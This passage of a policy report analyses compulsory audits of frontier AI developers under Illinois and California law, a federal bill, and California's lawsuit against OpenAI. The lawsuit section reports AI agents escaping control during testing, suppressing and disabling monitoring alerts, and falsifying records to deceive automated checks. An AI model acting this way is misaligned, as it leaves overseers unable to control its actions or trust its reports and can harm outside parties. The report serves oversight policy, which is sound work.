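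Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a particular payment model, because evidence on how well the alternatives work is limited. Direct payment by developers still looks like the worst long-term choice, given what happened in Gujarat and at Standard and Poor's. A compulsory pool that independently assigns evaluators seems the most promising, but only if it also pays for back-checks.

A pool would not remove a commercial conflict like Accenture's. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) suggests that an oversight board could forbid AI auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

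## Audits required by law in Illinois and California

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company at its invitation, which it can withdraw. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to be independently audited every year. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only American AI law with such a requirement. California has passed laws on who may audit AI systems, but it doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

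### The standard in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a developer can fall under the law without an office in Illinois, as long as people in the state can use its models.

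From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or safeguards. Akerman, another law firm, compares this to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

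The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Because one of the duties is to follow the framework, the auditor mostly holds the company to a standard the company wrote. The auditor can recommend better ways of ensuring compliance but doesn't have to say whether the framework is strong enough.

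A company that could be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises 200 hours of red teaming for every new model, and another promises "appropriate" red teaming. If both stop after 150 hours, the first has broken its framework, while the second has probably complied. An auditor would also have trouble with a rule that has two plausible readings, like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

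Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause would probably have met this requirement, since the company published the new policy and explained its reasons.

Regardless of how a framework is worded, developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers must not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it appears to cover what a company tells its auditor. An attestation would then carry legal as well as reputational risk. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and that exemption would probably have covered Anthropic's mistaken first answer to METR about pressure on the chain of thought.

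### The auditor's position in Illinois

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor doesn't need a licence, but must have demonstrated competence and experience in employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

This arrangement resembles the one that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. It is looser in some ways, since Illinois requires no certificate and doesn't limit how long an auditor can stay with a company. It has no back-checks either. A company must have an audit every year, but the law doesn't prevent it from replacing an auditor that wrote a harsh report. The law's penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor that wrote a lenient report would mainly risk its reputation.

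The rule on financial interests is hard to apply to a business partner such as Accenture because the law doesn't define "financial interest". If the term means only owning shares, Accenture could audit Anthropic as long as neither held shares in the other. If it also includes the income that Accenture earns by helping clients use Claude, Accenture could not do the audit.

Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. This is an improvement on an agreement that lets the company withhold material as confidential. But the text doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests on models, so a company could argue that "materials" means only documents. It also doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. If a company withheld important records, the attorney general could argue that it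 had failed to have the audit the law requires, but settling that might take a lawsuit.

Companies may require auditors to work on their premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect secrets but can make a finding hard to check. For example, an auditor who compares a monitoring log with the records of computing power needs to keep both, or at least the entries that don't match, so that someone else can repeat the comparison.

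The company must publish the audit report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. It can't veto an unfavourable report, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews in March and May. The company can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

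The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and the law gives them no routine right to the full report. This makes it hard for anyone outside the company, except the auditor, to judge whether a redaction was necessary. The law also doesn't give auditors the right to dispute redactions in public, as METR can at Anthropic. A better rule would let the attorney general read the full report in confidence.

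A company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is just under 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The fines alone probably won't deter a company that expects to gain from an early release, but a published report of a violation could worry customers, investors and courts.

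### California's registers

California's SB 53, the model for the Illinois law, already requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It does not require an independent audit, and neither does New York's RAISE Act, according to Cooley (2026). A developer that quietly ignored its framework would be breaking California law, but without an audit the state would have to find out another way, such as from a whistleblower.

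On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that could later support compulsory audits. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The companies they assess may pay them market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a designation, for instance over conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports.

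The law explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organisations. An earlier version would have created a state commission and had the state develop minimum safety standards, but amendments on 24 August removed both, according to BSA, a software industry group that welcomed the change. The Assembly then passed the bill 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). Companies still have some reason to volunteer, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system can treat an audit that follows the identified standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

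The second law, California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with state law must register. Because SB 53 makes following a safety framework a legal duty, an embedded evaluator who checks this for a developer may also have to register.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
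|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Audits from 2028 | Criteria due by 2028 | Registration compulsory from 2029 |
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Who receives the audit report? | The company, then the public and the state with redactions | No rule | The company |
| Penalty for a bad auditor | None | Can lose its designation | Can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general |

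California's AB 1405 has stricter independence rules than the Illinois law. It bars auditors from an audit if they have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Accenture would find it hard to pass this test as an auditor of Anthropic. Auditors also can't review their own work, so Goodfire could not audit training methods that it had helped OpenAI improve. Anyone who has worked on a matter for the company has to wait 12 months before auditing that matter.

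The wait doesn't apply to auditors who go to work for the company they audited. An earlier draft barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted version only stops individuals from seeking or negotiating one while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to OpenAI the day after finishing an audit of it, whereas senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before joining a bank they examined.

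Two other rules would help with problems that evaluators have already met. Reports must disclose material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, and auditors must keep supporting documents for ten years, which would be very difficult if a developer forbade note-taking. The law also forbids auditing organisations from retaliating against employees who tell the attorney general that the organisation is breaking the rules. This could protect someone in Carmen Segarra's position if their employer pressed them to abandon an independent judgement.

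Licensed accountants are exempt from many of these requirements if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards cover independence and record-keeping well, but accountants would still need people who can judge whether a test of a model is sound.

### The federal bill and the White House Accord

Congress is considering a national audit requirement. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with several colleagues. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It was not yet law in mid-November.

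The bill would set a different standard from the Illinois law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, says the bill would hold developers and their verifiers to a single public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". A company could not lower that standard by rewriting its framework. But "adequate" is also vague, and someone would have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

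The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable. Auditors would therefore have more to lose from a careless or lenient report than they do in Illinois. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. OpenAI supports the idea of compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

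The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is much weaker than any of these laws. The companies promised the president that they would work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord isn't legally binding, so no court could order a company to take back an auditor it had dismissed. The term "auditor or evaluator" is also broad enough to cover both a team with employee-like access and a firm that reads documents for a week, so OpenAI's four limited agreements could satisfy the accord.

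### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced those agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta also calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

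The state claims unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires a law written for AI, and no court has ruled on either.

Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", a number that comes from OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says the company reported to Bonta's office more than 80 cases in which its agents escaped its control during testing. These cases were not necessarily all confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor.

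Bonta had more leverage over OpenAI than an evaluator has. In 2025 he had approved the company's restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites a Politico report. His investigation was under way by early September, and in October his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. OpenAI may have given the figure in response to the subpoena or in earlier talks, but either way it would have known that the state could compel an answer.

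The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Apollo Research is assessing several claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The disclosure would count against that claim if agents did this on their own initiative, but the claim might still be true if OpenAI had only found that they could.

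OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. In September, OpenAI had also published a policy of leaning towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". These answers are relevant to the charge of secrecy, but most of them describe what OpenAI did after July, and much of the suit is about its earlier conduct.

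It's unclear how many of the 80 incidents were known to outside evaluators. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the incidents outnumber those that OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. Pravda.ru is a weak source on an American complaint, but the claim is plausible. The questions agreed for the Hugging Face investigation covered one attack over less than three weeks, so the investigators had no mandate to count other incidents. OpenAI had privately reported some incidents to METR earlier in the year, and METR may have known of cases that it could not publish.

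CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, a Reuters report, says that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. But a single state office, with no staff embedded at OpenAI, obtained a total that no evaluator had published. An evaluator with a right to see the company's incident log could also have obtained that total, perhaps much earlier.

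The total still relies on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI could have missed incidents, as Anthropic did. It also depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. The state may obtain the underlying records during the lawsuit, and it could then hire experts to look for incidents that OpenAI never logged.

Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but few of the 80 cases would have qualified. Most of the definition requires death, injury, or a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Without such harm, an incident qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify because some agents falsified their records to deceive automated checks, but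 an agent merely straying onto an outside website would not. An auditor could still find such cases during the annual audit if they asked for the full log.

The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. The state's more serious demands are for remedies that no evaluator can impose. It wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

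### What compulsion can and can't fix

The law is most useful against developers that refuse to cooperate. In Illinois, a large developer cannot decline an audit, and courts can enforce a subpoena. But a company can still refuse in part, for instance by arguing that records which take a long time to collect aren't "reasonably necessary". Legislators could reduce this problem by listing records that auditors must always receive, such as a full index of internal model use, the incident log and the results of discontinued tests, and by giving auditors a right to interview staff in private.

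Neither state's law protects auditors from dismissal. Illinois could, for example, require developers to keep an auditor for a fixed three-year term and to explain any earlier change publicly. That would prevent a company from punishing a harsh report and limit the long relationships that seem to have made rating agencies more generous. Assigning auditors independently would be better still, but it would require an agency that could judge who was qualified.

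Secret redactions are the easiest of these problems to fix. Illinois already requires companies to mark and justify what they remove, and a short amendment would let the auditor comment on each redaction.

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California requires them to follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Accountants have such standards for checking whether a manager signed a document, but nobody has one for judging whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. A statute can't supply that missing method. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had run every test in its framework even if the model had recognised all of them as tests.

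Compulsory audits will also need many more qualified people. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise. If ten developers each needed a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 60 specialists in total. METR and Apollo Research together had between 36 and 70 staff in all roles at the start of 2026. Large accounting and consulting firms could hire more people quickly, but they would compete with AI companies for the same few experts.
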